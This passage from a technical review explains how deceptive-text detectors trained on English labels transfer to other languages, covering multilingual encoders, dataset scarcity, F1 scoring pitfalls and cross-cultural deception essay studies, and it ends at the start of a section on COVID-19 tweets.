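# Detecting Deceptive Text Across Languages: Cross-Lingual Transfer When Labelled Data Are Scarce

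## How a detector trained in one language can be used in another

A deception detector is a program that takes in a text, such as a hotel review, a news article or a tweet, and labels it "deceptive" or "not deceptive". Boumber, Verma and Qachfar (2024), in *A Roadmap for Multilingual, Multimodal Domain Independent Deception Detection*, call this the typical form of the task, though some datasets use several grades. Detectors learn from examples that people have labelled, and most of those examples are in English. Many languages have one small labelled set, or none.

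One remedy for scarce labels is cross-lingual transfer, in which researchers train a detector on labelled texts in one language (the source language) and use it on texts in another (the target language). This became much easier from 2018, when companies began to release neural networks already trained on text in about a hundred languages. What such a detector can learn depends first on what its labels record.

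### Intent and veracity

Deceptive text, in the strict sense, is text written to mislead. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) gives the example of two people who argue that the Earth is flat, one who believes it and one who believes that the Earth is round. Their texts would get different intent labels, which record whether the writer meant to deceive, but the same veracity label, which records whether the content is true. A true sentence can also be deceptive, as when someone who thinks that the Sun circles the Earth writes the opposite to appear informed.

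| What the writer believes | What the writer claims | Intent label | Veracity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is flat | The Earth is flat | not deceptive | false |
| The Earth is round | The Earth is flat | deceptive | false |
| The Sun circles the Earth | The Earth circles the Sun | deceptive | true |

An annotator or fact-checker can label the veracity of any text by comparing it with the evidence. But as Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024) point out in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, nobody can label intent after a text is written, because it depends on what the writer had in mind. Readers are poor at guessing intent, since they tend to believe what other people say. Researchers therefore usually ask people to lie and record who did.

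Velutharambath and colleagues (2024) built the German corpus DeFaBel by asking participants to convince a reader of statements such as "eating watermelon seeds will cause indigestion", whether or not they believed them. Participants gave their own opinion only afterwards, and arguments against the writer's own belief counted as deceptive. This yielded 643 deceptive texts and 388 honest ones. For most earlier collections, people were told to write a fake review or a false opinion. Velutharambath and colleagues object that such writers concentrate on producing a deceptive text and may not want to deceive anyone.

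Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot determine a writer's intention, as Boumber and colleagues (2024) note. Datasets of real news and social media posts mostly carry veracity labels, so text that someone has judged false stands in for deceptive text. False statements are probably deceptive more often than true ones, but Boumber and colleagues expect the correlation to be far from perfect. Veracity labels do not separate honest mistakes from lies, so a detector trained on them can only learn to find falsehood, or whatever happens to accompany falsehood in its training set.

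### From tokens to a label

Multilingual encoders make transfer possible. An encoder here is a transformer, a type of neural network that turns each piece of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) while taking the rest of the text into account. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed the design at Google in *BERT*, and later multilingual encoders keep most of it.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into subword tokens. It keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into parts, so a fixed vocabulary can cover any text. The English BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes XLM-R, an encoder for 100 languages with a single vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. Because the languages share this vocabulary, a numeral, proper name or word stem common to Spanish and Italian becomes the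 same token in both.

The next step, pretraining, needs no labels. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT's training program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the network. A multilingual encoder is trained the same way on text from many languages. Without adjustment, most of that text would be English, so Conneau and colleagues sampled each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to the power 0.3. A language with a thousandth as much text as English is then sampled about an eighth as often.

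To classify a whole text, the network needs one vector for all of it. The tokenizer therefore puts a special token at the front of every text, and the vector that comes out at that position, h, serves as a summary. In the smaller ("base") versions of these encoders it has 768 numbers. A linear layer on top turns it into a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a 2026 guide to fast classifiers, gives the formula:

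p(y | x) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here x is the text and y is the label. W is a table of weights with one row per label, b holds one number per label, and softmax turns the two resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, this adds 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 new parameters to the 270 million in the base version of XLM-R.

Fine-tuning then uses the source-language labels. For each labelled text, the training program computes the penalty −log p(correct label) and slightly adjusts all the parameters, in both the encoder and the new layer, to reduce it. Adjusting the encoder matters because, as Devlin and colleagues warn, the summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. For each result in the BERT paper, fine-tuning the pretrained network takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

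After fine-tuning on English, the detector can be applied to target-language texts without further changes. Each text goes through the same tokenizer, encoder and linear layer, and XLM-R receives no label for the text's language. The linear layer divides the space of summary vectors with a flat boundary, and fine-tuning on English places deceptive English texts on one side and honest ones on the other. Transfer to Turkish, for example, succeeds to the extent that deceptive Turkish texts fall on the same side as deceptive English ones.

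Classifying a text from a single summary vector can discard useful information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites work by Behrendt and colleagues that found such information in the other tokens and the intermediate layers. This loss could hurt deception detection more than a task such as sorting news by topic, if the signs of a lie are small words scattered through a text.

### Why meanings line up, and why signs of lying may not

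Multilingual encoders such as XLM-R place words with similar meanings close together whatever their language, in what García Ferrero (2024) describes in *Cross-lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* as a shared vector space. English "vaccine" and Turkish "aşı" are aligned in this way even though XLM-R's pretraining text contains no paired translations. The alignment is a by-product of learning to predict hidden words. As He, Gao and Chen (2021) explain in *DeBERTaV3*, this training pulls the vectors of tokens with similar meanings together, because such tokens fit the same gaps. A multilingual encoder uses one set of parameters to do this for every language. Tokens that appear in several languages help to align them. For example, "COVID-19" and "Pfizer" appear near "vaccine" in English and near "aşı" in Turkish. However, shared tokens may not be the main cause. Conneau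 and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that BERT models for single languages arrive at similar representations, which would explain part of the effect.

Pretraining may not teach an encoder to represent deception, because knowing whether the writer believed a sentence hardly helps in guessing a missing word, while topic and grammar help a great deal. The signs of deception may also differ between languages. In their 2025 study, Velutharambath and colleagues review research in which liars from individualistic cultures say "I" less often, apparently to distance themselves from the lie, while liars from collectivistic cultures say it more. Some languages also let writers omit the pronoun. A detector that learned from English to associate fewer uses of "I" with deception could do no better than chance, or even worse, in a language where that pattern is absent or reversed. People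 writing in a second language also give simpler and less detailed accounts, which look like lies by the usual criteria even when they are true. Researchers still disagree about whether any signs of lying are universal.

A detector trained on veracity labels can transfer to another language by recognising false claims from its training data. The claim that vaccines contain microchips means the same in every language, so a detector trained on English examples of it has a fair chance of catching it in Turkish. Recognising familiar claims would not help it catch a rumour that circulates only in Turkey.

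### The encoders

Most work in this field uses one of three encoders. mBERT is the multilingual version of BERT, pretrained on Wikipedia in about a hundred languages. Facebook AI pretrained XLM-R on more than two terabytes of filtered web text instead, which provided on average about a hundred times more text for languages that had little on Wikipedia. Microsoft's mDeBERTa uses the same web corpus but a different training task, in which a smaller network fills hidden positions with plausible words and the main network learns to identify which tokens are replacements.

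That exercise pushes the vectors of similar tokens apart again, which works against the smaller network's masked-word training. To avoid this conflict, He and colleagues let only the masked-word training change the shared token vectors and gave the main network a separate correction to add to them.

XNLI tests, in 15 languages, whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. With English training labels only, mDeBERTa reached 79.8% accuracy, 3.6 points more than the base version of XLM-R. The large version of XLM-R reached 80.9%, 14.6 points more than mBERT. A model that scores higher on XNLI may not be better at detecting deceptive text.

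### Four ways to cross over

In zero-shot transfer, the detector is trained on labelled texts in the source language and then applied to the target language without any labelled examples from it. Fine-tuning produces many candidate versions of a detector, and if researchers choose the one that scores best on labelled target-language texts, they have used target-language labels after all. Conneau and colleagues acknowledge that their own way of choosing models is not fully zero-shot for this reason, but defend it because a small labelled sample is often available in practice. Few-shot transfer uses such a sample openly by adding it to the training data.

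Machine translation offers two more methods. In translate-train, the labelled source-language texts are translated into the target language, and the detector trains on the result. In translate-test, the detector trains on the original texts, and each incoming target-language text is translated into the source language before the detector reads it. García Ferrero shows that labels attached to particular words, such as names in a sentence, can be hard to transfer to a translation. Text classification avoids this problem because the label belongs to the whole text and can be copied to the translation. Copying the label is clearly right for veracity, since a good translation of a false claim is also false. It is more doubtful for intent, because the translated text still comes from a liar but may have lost the wording that gave the liar away.

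### Two kinds of scarcity

Researchers call a language "low-resource" when it has little text of any kind or few labelled examples for the task at hand. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Hedderich, Lange and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate dimensions. Yongning Na, a language of China with 40,000 speakers, has about 3,000 written sentences available, far too few for pretraining. Turkish and Polish have plenty of text but very few examples labelled for misinformation.

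Transfer can make up for missing labels if the encoder already handles the target language, but too little text in that language makes the encoder worse at handling it. Conneau and colleagues found that pretraining a BERT-like model usually takes at least a few hundred megabytes of text. Training one model on more languages at first helps those with little text, but all the languages share the model's limited capacity. When they went from 7 languages to 100 without enlarging the model, accuracy on XNLI fell from 71.8% to 67.7%.

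Most languages have too little text available. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on their available resources, from web corpora to dictionaries. They found that 73.6% scored below 10, and more than half of those scored zero. Newer encoders cover more languages, with 1,833 for mmBERT against 99 for XLM-R in the same count. However, coverage only means that the training text included a language, and doesn't show how well the encoder handles it.

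Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi found it, or a similar term, applied to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, a 2024 review of 150 papers, found little agreement on a definition. Readers therefore have to check which shortage the researchers mean in each paper.

### How few labels there are

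In *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Misinformation Detection* (2023), Ozcelik, Yenicesu and colleagues list 17 labelled misinformation datasets from social media for English, 3 for Arabic, and 1 each for Chinese, Turkish and Polish. They call the list incomplete, especially for English, so the gap between English and the other languages was probably wider.

A broader survey that also covers news articles is somewhat more encouraging. *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages* (Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer, 2024) lists 34 public datasets that include languages outside a group of seven well-supplied ones. Eighteen cover a single language: four in Urdu, three in Bangla, two each in Danish and Persian, and one each in Portuguese, Filipino, Dutch, Slovak, Kurdish, Amharic and Tamil. Half of these hold fewer than 4,000 texts, and the smallest, in Danish,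 holds 220.

The commonly used English datasets are much larger. *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (2026) lists four with 10,000 to 72,000 items each, and a newer set of Polish news articles that human annotators labelled for disinformation. For India, *BhashaSutra* (2026) adds datasets in Malayalam and romanised Manipuri, and many in Hindi. The counts from 2023 are therefore out of date, but English still has much more labelled data.

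The multilingual collections contain fewer items in any one language than their totals suggest. FakeCovid, a set of fact-checked pandemic claims, has 5,182 items in 40 languages, an average of about 130 per language. Pooling several collections would provide more data, but *When Scale Meets Diversity* (2025) reports that each uses its own set of verdicts, and these do not map neatly onto one another.

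Labels that record whether a writer intended to deceive are even scarcer. Most collections of deliberate lies are in English, and DeFaBel was the first public one in German when it appeared in 2024. Velutharambath and colleagues could name studies in Bulgarian, Romanian, Italian, Russian, Dutch, Spanish and Korean, but most of these used lies that had no consequences for the writer if they failed.

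Labels are hard to obtain, and money only partly solves the problem. A veracity label takes time and an annotator who knows the subject well enough to settle a disputed claim. Hedderich and colleagues note that suitable experts are hard to find for some languages and fields. An intent label requires recruiting writers and, with a design like DeFaBel's, asking each writer about every statement. Label quality suffers too. Wang and colleagues complain that it is often unclear from reports on existing datasets how the annotators worked, and that some fact-checking datasets may lack thorough verification.

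### Keeping score

Suppose a detector reads 100 texts, of which 20 are deceptive according to their labels.

| | Detector answers "deceptive" | Detector answers "not deceptive" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled deceptive | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Labelled not deceptive | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the detector's "deceptive" answers that are right, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the deceptive texts that it finds, 15 of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

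F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. The same calculation for the other class gives a precision of 70/75, a recall of 70/80 and an F1 of 0.90.

There are two common ways to combine the classes' F1 scores. Macro F1 is the plain average, (0.67 + 0.90)/2 = 0.78. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, 0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.86. The weighted score is higher here because the detector does better on the larger class.

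Weighted F1 can flatter a detector that has learned nothing. Take one that always gives the label of the commonest class, and let p be that class's share of the texts. It finds every member of the class, so recall is 1. A share p of its answers are right, so precision is p, and F1 for that class is 2p/(1 + p). It never gives any other label, so F1 for every other class is 0. Weighting by size leaves

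constant-answer weighted F1 = p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p)

With two classes of equal size, this is 0.33. It rises to 0.71 in the example above, where p is 0.8, and to 0.85 when p is 0.9. Macro F1 is much stricter. With two classes, a constant answer scores p/(1 + p), which is never more than 0.5.

The datasets in Ozcelik and colleagues' transfer experiments show how much the baseline can vary between languages. The shares below are based on the true and false posts in the test sets.

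| Test language | Commonest label | Its share, p | Constant-answer weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | false | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Turkish | false | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Polish | true | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Arabic | false | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Chinese | true | 0.84 | 0.76 |

A weighted F1 of 0.70 would be respectable in English but poor in Chinese. The most common label also differs between languages, which can make a transferred detector perform badly for reasons that have little to do with language. A detector that learned from the English posts only that most are false, and so always answered "false", would score 0.57 in English and 0.06 in Polish.

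## Lies written on request in several languages

Most collections with intent labels consist of lies written on request. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2014), in *Cross-cultural Deception Detection*, built one that several later teams have used to compare languages. They asked people in the United States, India and Mexico for short essays on abortion, the death penalty and a best friend. Each participant wrote an honest essay on a topic and then a deceptive one. On abortion and the death penalty, the deceptive essay argued against the writer's real opinion, as if in a debate. In the deceptive essay on a best friend, participants described someone they disliked as their best friend.

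The Americans and Indians were recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and wrote in English. Too few Mexicans responded there, so Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea turned to personal contacts, and the Spanish set was still smaller. The collection later included essays in Romanian.

| Country | Language | Honest essays | Deceptive essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 300 | 300 |
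| India | English | 300 | 300 |
| Mexico | Spanish | 175 | 175 |
| Romania | Romanian | 435 | 435 |

In the first three sets, honest essays averaged 81 words and deceptive ones 62. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea suggest that the deceptive essays were shorter because lying is harder work. Participants always wrote the honest essay first, so boredom may also have shortened the second. In either case, a detector can use length as a clue, but that clue may be missing from lies told outside such an experiment.

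### Transfer before multilingual encoders

Multilingual encoders did not exist in 2014, so Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea used a support vector machine, an older type of classifier for which people choose what to count. They tried counting how often each word appears and how often words from each class in LIWC appear. LIWC is a dictionary that sorts about 2,200 English words and word stems into some 70 classes, such as negations and references to oneself. The Spanish LIWC has the same classes, so a classifier trained on class counts from English essays can be applied to Spanish ones without translation. For the word counts, they used translate-train, machine-translating the English essays into Spanish and training on the result.

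Half of the essays are deceptive, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three topics. The last column shows accuracy using only LIWC's linguistic classes, such as pronouns and negations.

| Training essays | Test essays | Word counts | Linguistic classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | United States | 65.5% | 69.6% |
| India | India | 54.7% | 60.1% |
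| Mexico | Mexico | 58.0% | 72.8% |
| United States | India | 56.0% | 59.6% |
| India | United States | 54.1% | 60.9% |
| United States | Mexico | 62.1% | 64.9% |
| India | Mexico | 57.8% | 59.3% |

The 72.8% for Mexico is doubtful. The paper gives the Mexican essays on abortion and on the death penalty identical scores in every LIWC column, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Someone probably copied a row by mistake.

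Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea conclude that training on another country's essays works better than guessing but worse than training on the country's own. With word counts as features, this doesn't hold for Mexico, where training on translated American essays gave 62.1% accuracy and training on Mexican essays gave 58.0%. The difference is within the margin of error for 350 essays, and there were more American essays to train on. Still, the change of language did not visibly reduce accuracy. A classifier trained on Indian essays and tested on American ones, both in English, was only 54.1% accurate, against 65.5% for one trained on American essays.

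### A re-test with BERT

In 2025, another team re-tested the American, Indian and Mexican essays with BERT. For the within-topic test, they split the essays on one topic into ten parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine. For the cross-topic test, they trained on two topics and tested on the third.

| Detector | Essays | Within topics | Across topics |
|---|---|---|---|
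| English BERT | United States | 87.17% | 94.68% |
| English BERT | India | 90.50% | 96.06% |
| English BERT | Mexico | 60.73% | 67.20% |
| Multilingual BERT | Mexico | 82.99% | 90.14% |

On the Spanish essays, multilingual BERT beat English BERT by more than 22 points in both tests, which shows the value of pretraining on Spanish text. Both detectors learned from labelled Spanish essays, so the result isn't evidence for zero-shot transfer. English BERT still did better than chance. The team suggests that English BERT's pretraining text contained some Spanish or that the two languages share enough subword tokens to help.

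The team also tested three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families) on the American essays. When prompted without examples, all three had an accuracy close to zero. A model that always gave the same verdict would be right half of the time, so most of their answers can't have been usable verdicts. With five labelled examples in the prompt, the better ones reached about 50%, which is no better than chance. The best fine-tuned model, Mistral, reached 71.13% within topics, well below BERT. These results are a poor guide to prompting in general because the models were small, and the versions of Mistral and Llama that the team lists are base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. More recent tests of larger models come later, with the African languages and Bangla.

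### Why did scores rise on unseen topics?

A detector usually does worse on a topic that was missing from its training data. In the re-test, all four BERT scores rose by 5.6 to 7.5 points instead. The team suggests that the detectors may have learned signs of lying that don't depend on the topic, and that having more training data may also explain the rise. For English, the cross-topic detectors trained on 400 essays and the within-topic ones on 180. A test with equal numbers of training essays would separate the two explanations.

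More data did not help every detector. When the team repeated the 2014 word-count experiment on the American essays, the support vector machine did worse across topics (60.58%) than within them, whereas in the original experiment it did better across topics (72.79%). The team could not explain the difference without the original code. The same people wrote about all three topics, so a detector tested on an unseen topic may still have been trained on essays by the same writers.

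Other teams that fine-tuned BERT on essays from this collection got much lower scores. In *Improving Cross-domain, Cross-lingual and Multi-modal Deception Detection*, Panda and Levitan (2022) reached 61.3%. In *Deception Detection in Text and Its Relation to the Cultural Dimension*, Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues (2021) reached 74% on the American essays with English BERT and 65% on the Mexican ones with multilingual BERT.

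The three experiments differ in several ways:

- **Amount of data.** Panda and Levitan used 400 essays in total, 320 for training and 80 for testing. Papantoniou and colleagues used all 600 American essays and trained on 70% of them.
- **Topics.** Both of these teams mixed the three topics in training and testing, whereas the 2025 team kept them apart.
- **Testing.** The 2025 team averaged over ten test parts or three test topics, and the other two teams each used a single test set.
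- **When training stopped.** The 2025 team trained for three passes through the data. The other two stopped when results on a held-out set no longer improved.

With 80 test essays, chance alone can move a score by about 11 points in either direction. That is too little to explain the gap between 61.3% and 87.17%, and no team tested which of the other differences matters. The advantage of multilingual over English BERT on Spanish is a more reliable finding than the 90% itself because the team measured both detectors under the same conditions.

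The advantage seems to come from having Spanish in the pretraining text rather than many languages. Papantoniou and colleagues also tried a BERT model pretrained only on Spanish. On the Mexican essays, the Spanish model scored 70% and multilingual BERT scored 69%, averaged over two versions of each detector.

### Training in one language and testing in another

Papantoniou and colleagues also ran true zero-shot tests, which used no labels from the target language to train or choose the model. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT on 80% of the essays from one country, used the other 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested the detector on the essays from another country. They repeated this with 3,685 other English texts, which were reviews of hotels, electronics and books, plus stories from a radio quiz in which panellists try to fool a listener.

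| Training texts | Tested on United States | Tested on India | Tested on Mexico | Tested on Romania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American essays | – | 60.0% | 69.9% | 63.4% |
| Indian essays | 68.0% | – | 67.0% | 61.0% |
| Mexican essays | 60.3% | 57.8% | – | 64.8% |
| Romanian essays | 61.5% | 54.6% | 65.6% | – |
| Other English texts | 51.0% | 50.3% | 59.2% | 56.0% |

The detector trained on American essays scored 69.9% in Spanish, while multilingual BERT trained on Spanish labels had scored 65%. In Romanian, the figures were 63.4% and 61%. These results suggest that little was lost by using English labels. They don't show that English labels are better than Spanish ones, because the scores for training in the target language come from only a fifth of the essays, about 70 for Mexico.

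Training on the other English texts was no use for judging American essays (51.0%, last row), even though the language was the same. Training on Mexican essays gave 60.3%, although they were in Spanish and about a tenth as numerous. In this experiment, matching the kind of text mattered more than matching the language.

Two further datasets support this. One contains Dutch product reviews by students in Belgium, and the other contains Russian accounts of subjects such as how the writer spent the previous day. Every transfer to or from either dataset scored between 44% and 55%. The Russian result is hard to interpret because detectors trained on the Russian texts did little better than chance even on Russian. The Dutch result is more informative because multilingual BERT reached 80% on the Dutch texts after training on Dutch labels. It could tell the honest reviews from the deceptive ones,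 but what it learned did not transfer to the other datasets.

Transfer is unusually easy with these essays because writers in every country had the same topics and instructions. Papantoniou and colleagues suggest that shared vocabulary may explain part of the success. A detector could also score well just by recognising which opinion an essay expresses. If most writers in two countries sincerely oppose the death penalty, for instance, most essays in favour of it are deceptive in both.

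Capuozzo and colleagues (2020) followed a similar plan for DecOp, an English and Italian corpus of honest and deceptive opinions on disputed subjects. Its Italian part has about 2,500 texts. In *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025) combined the English part with nine other English datasets into a training set of about 27,000 texts. They fine-tuned XLM-R and six large language models of up to 14 billion parameters on this set, then tested them on texts in other languages, including the Italian part of DecOp and the Mexican and Romanian essays.

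Fine-tuning on English labels generally worked better than prompting the same models, even when the test texts were not in English. The advantage was large for English and Dutch and smaller for Italian, Spanish and Romanian. On the Italian texts, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 did best. This is real zero-shot transfer, but the training set contained the English half of the same corpus, so the detectors had again been trained on the kind of text they were tested on.

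### Individualist and collectivist cultures

Papantoniou and colleagues (2021) mainly asked whether people from different cultures lie differently. Experiments with human judges gave them reason to think so. In three earlier studies, people judging whether someone was lying were right 54% to 59% of the time when the speaker or writer came from their own culture, but only 49% to 51% of the time when the speaker or writer came from another.

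The study compared individualist cultures, where people are expected to look after themselves and their immediate families, with collectivist ones, where ties to the group are stronger. It used country as a stand-in for culture and took each country's individualism score from a widely used scale by Geert Hofstede. The United States scores 91 and Belgium 75, while India scores 48, Russia 39, and Mexico and Romania 30 each. The study reports eleven datasets in five languages, but the eleventh combines the five American ones.

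For each dataset, the researchers counted features such as pronouns, verb tenses, emotional words and references to places, and tested which of them differed between honest and deceptive texts. They found several patterns:

- Emotional words separated honest from deceptive texts in the American and Dutch datasets but not in the collectivist ones.
- Deceptive texts contained more references to places in Mexico and Romania. In the combined American data, honest texts did.
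- In almost all datasets, the past tense was more common in honest texts and the present tense in deceptive ones.
- Pronouns gave mixed results. "I" and related words went with honesty in the American essays, as expected for an individualist culture, but also in the Romanian ones.

The last result doesn't fit the theory that liars in collectivist cultures say "I" more often. However, the psychologists who proposed it found the difference only when people lied about experiences. Pronoun use did not vary this way when people lied about opinions, as they do in most of these essays.

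A more serious weakness in the comparison of cultures is that most of the individualist datasets are reviews, while all the collectivist ones are essays, so a difference between the two groups may come from the kind of text rather than the culture. For example, negative emotional words were a sign of honesty in the individualist reviews but of deception in the American essays.

The cleanest comparison is between the American and Indian essays, which share a language, topics and instructions. Fifteen features differed significantly between honest and deceptive essays by Americans, but only three did in essays by Indians. A simple classifier using these features reached 71% on the American essays and 54% on the Indian ones. Papantoniou and colleagues suggest that Indians may express deception differently, or that people writing in a second language may have fewer ways to vary their style and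 so write much the same whether or not they are lying. These data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

However, the 2025 BERT results were slightly higher for the Indian essays than for the American ones, so the Indian essays must contain some usable difference that the counted features missed.

### Are there universal signs of lying?

Cross-lingual transfer of intent labels would be much easier to trust if deception left the same traces in every language, but researchers disagree about whether there are shared traces even in English. Boumber and colleagues describe a 2019 review by Gröndahl and Asokan, who found earlier results contradictory and concluded that there was no evidence that deception leaves a trace in a writer's style. Verma and colleagues later concluded the opposite, using more than 50,000 English texts that covered several kinds of deception. They found that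 BERT and a related model did well on one kind after training on a mixture of others. Boumber and colleagues say it is unknown whether other languages have such shared signs.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a different kind of deception. Some researchers have called the essays on abortion, the death penalty and best friends a "multi-domain" collection. Boumber and colleagues reject this label because only the topic changes. They say domains differ when the deceiver has a different goal, as in phishing, job scams or political lies. By that standard, the high cross-topic scores from 2025 are not evidence of universal signs of deception.

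Panda and Levitan, who also studied transfer to Bulgarian and Arabic tweets, used BERT to test transfer between five English datasets: the essays, news articles, one-sentence truths and lies on any subject, hotel reviews and political statements. About 65% of the political statements are deceptive. The other four datasets have equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts.

| Trained on | News | One-sentence lies | Essays | Hotel reviews | Political statements |
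|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | **78.6%** | 51.8% | 50.0% | 57.2% | 62.0% |
| One-sentence lies | 47.4% | **64.2%** | 40.0% | 47.8% | 58.1% |
| Essays | 56.6% | 50.4% | **61.3%** | 45.6% | 50.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 52.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% | **90.9%** | 45.3% |
| Political statements | 50.0% | 50.4% | 50.0% | 50.6% | **67.4%** |

The detector trained on hotel reviews correctly classified 90.9% of other hotel reviews, but its accuracy on the other four datasets was between 45.3% and 55.0%. Accuracy was 55% or less in 16 of the table's 20 transfers. Elsewhere in the paper, Panda and Levitan seem to treat the rows as the test data rather than the training data, so the direction of any single transfer is uncertain. This matters little for the hotel reviews, because accuracy in the other direction was also low, between 45.6% and 57.2%. If a detector can fail like this within English, a failure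 in Turkish or Romanian may have nothing to do with the language.

The high score on hotel reviews may come from telling two groups of writers apart rather than from detecting lies. The honest reviews came from travel websites, and the deceptive ones from paid workers asked to invent them. Papantoniou and colleagues found a clear case of a similar problem in a set of book reviews, on which a simple word-count classifier scored 100%. The honest and deceptive reviews were about different books, so names such as "Stephen" distinguished them.

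Training on several kinds of deception at once, as Verma and colleagues did, has not always helped. Panda and Levitan trained on four of their datasets, tested on the fifth, and scored between 44.7% and 55.0%. When Papantoniou and colleagues did the same with five American datasets and simpler classifiers, their best results ranged from 57% to 67%. The two highest came from datasets in which about two thirds of the texts are deceptive, where the classifiers did no better than labelling every text deceptive.

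Panda and Levitan then tried to choose one suitable training set for each test set. They averaged BERT's vectors for all the texts in a dataset and measured how far apart two datasets were:

distance = (1 − cosine of the angle between the two average vectors) / 2

This distance is 0 when the averages point in the same direction and 1 when they point in opposite directions. Its correlation with transfer accuracy was −0.519, so closer datasets tended to give better transfer. Training on the nearest dataset beat both a random choice and a combination of all the others in three cases out of five. For the essays, it gave 50.1% accuracy, worse than either alternative. The method needs no labels from the test set, but its best accuracy was only 62.0%.

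A weak linguistic signal of deception would be consistent with the conflicting findings. Papantoniou and colleagues (2025) looked for language features that differed at least moderately between honest and deceptive texts by human writers. They found none in eight of ten datasets, and the two exceptions were both sets of reviews. Several datasets showed smaller differences. When they asked a language model to write honest and deceptive texts, the differences were larger and much the same for every culture. A detector tested on such generated texts could therefore appear to work better, and across more cultures, than it would on human writing.

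Boumber and colleagues think it is probably too ambitious to build a detector that needs no labelled examples of a new kind of deception. They propose instead to give a large language model a searchable store of examples in many languages. For each new text, the system would look up related examples and add them to the prompt. Their roadmap includes no experiments, but the same group tested a version of the idea later in 2024. According to Papantoniou and colleagues, language models with such a store did fairly well, but fine-tuning a small set of added parameters worked better.

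## COVID-19 tweets: from English to Bulgarian and Arabic

Unlike the essays in the previous section, tweets are not labelled for the writer's intent, so detectors are trained on readers' judgements instead. In 2021, a group led from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) ran a shared task on tweets about COVID-19 in English, Bulgarian and Arabic. In a shared task, teams train on the same data, and the organisers score their answers on texts with hidden labels. Panda and Levitan were one of the ten teams that entered. They also used the data to measure how much a detector trained in one language gains from a few dozen labelled tweets in another.

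### Seven questions per tweet

Shaar, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic*, list the yes/no questions that the detectors had to answer:

1. Does the tweet contain a factual claim that someone could verify?
2. Does it appear to contain false information?
3. Would it affect or interest the general public?
4. Is it harmful to society, a person, a company or a product?
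5. Should a professional fact-checker verify it?
6. Is it harmful to society?
7. Should it get the attention of a government body?

Only the second question concerns falsehood. Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, explain that annotators judged whether a claim seemed false, not whether it was. Clues included the tweet's style and the credibility of any source it cited. QCRI also instructed annotators, in its *Annotation Instructions Tutorial*, to open the tweet itself where necessary and judge it as of the time of posting. Although the result resembles a veracity label, it records the annotators' impression, which they formed partly from information that is unavailable to a text-only detector.

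Annotators often disagreed about such impressions. Alam and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was above 0.9 for the first question, but between about 0.4 and 0.5 for most of the subjective ones.

If a tweet contained no verifiable claim, annotators skipped questions 2 to 5 and the data have blanks there. These blanks complicate the scoring.

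### Which language had the fewest labels?

The full training data for this task contain 869 English tweets, 3,000 Bulgarian and 2,536 Arabic, although English usually has the most labels. But the organisers released some of the data late, and Panda and Levitan (2021), in *Detecting Multilingual COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media via Contextualized Embeddings*, ran most of their experiments on the first release, in which Arabic was by far the smallest set.

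| Language | Training, first release | Training, full | Development, first release | Development, full | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 451 | 869 | 53 | 53 | 418 |
| Bulgarian | 3,000 | 3,000 | 350 | 350 | 357 |
| Arabic | 198 | 2,536 | 20 | 520 | 1,000 |

The development set consists of labelled tweets that teams could use to try out their detectors before the test. In 2022, Panda and Levitan reprinted their transfer scores beside the larger training sizes, which makes it look as if they used 2,536 Arabic tweets to get those scores.

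The first release seems to be the pilot collection of Alam and colleagues, whose 504 English and 218 Arabic tweets match the totals of the training and development sets above. Annotators thought that 37 of the English tweets appeared false, so a detector trained on the English part had at most 37 examples of false information to learn from.

The collection has since grown. Alam, Shaar and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic*, describe a version with 16,000 tweets that adds Dutch.

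### One encoder, seven verdicts

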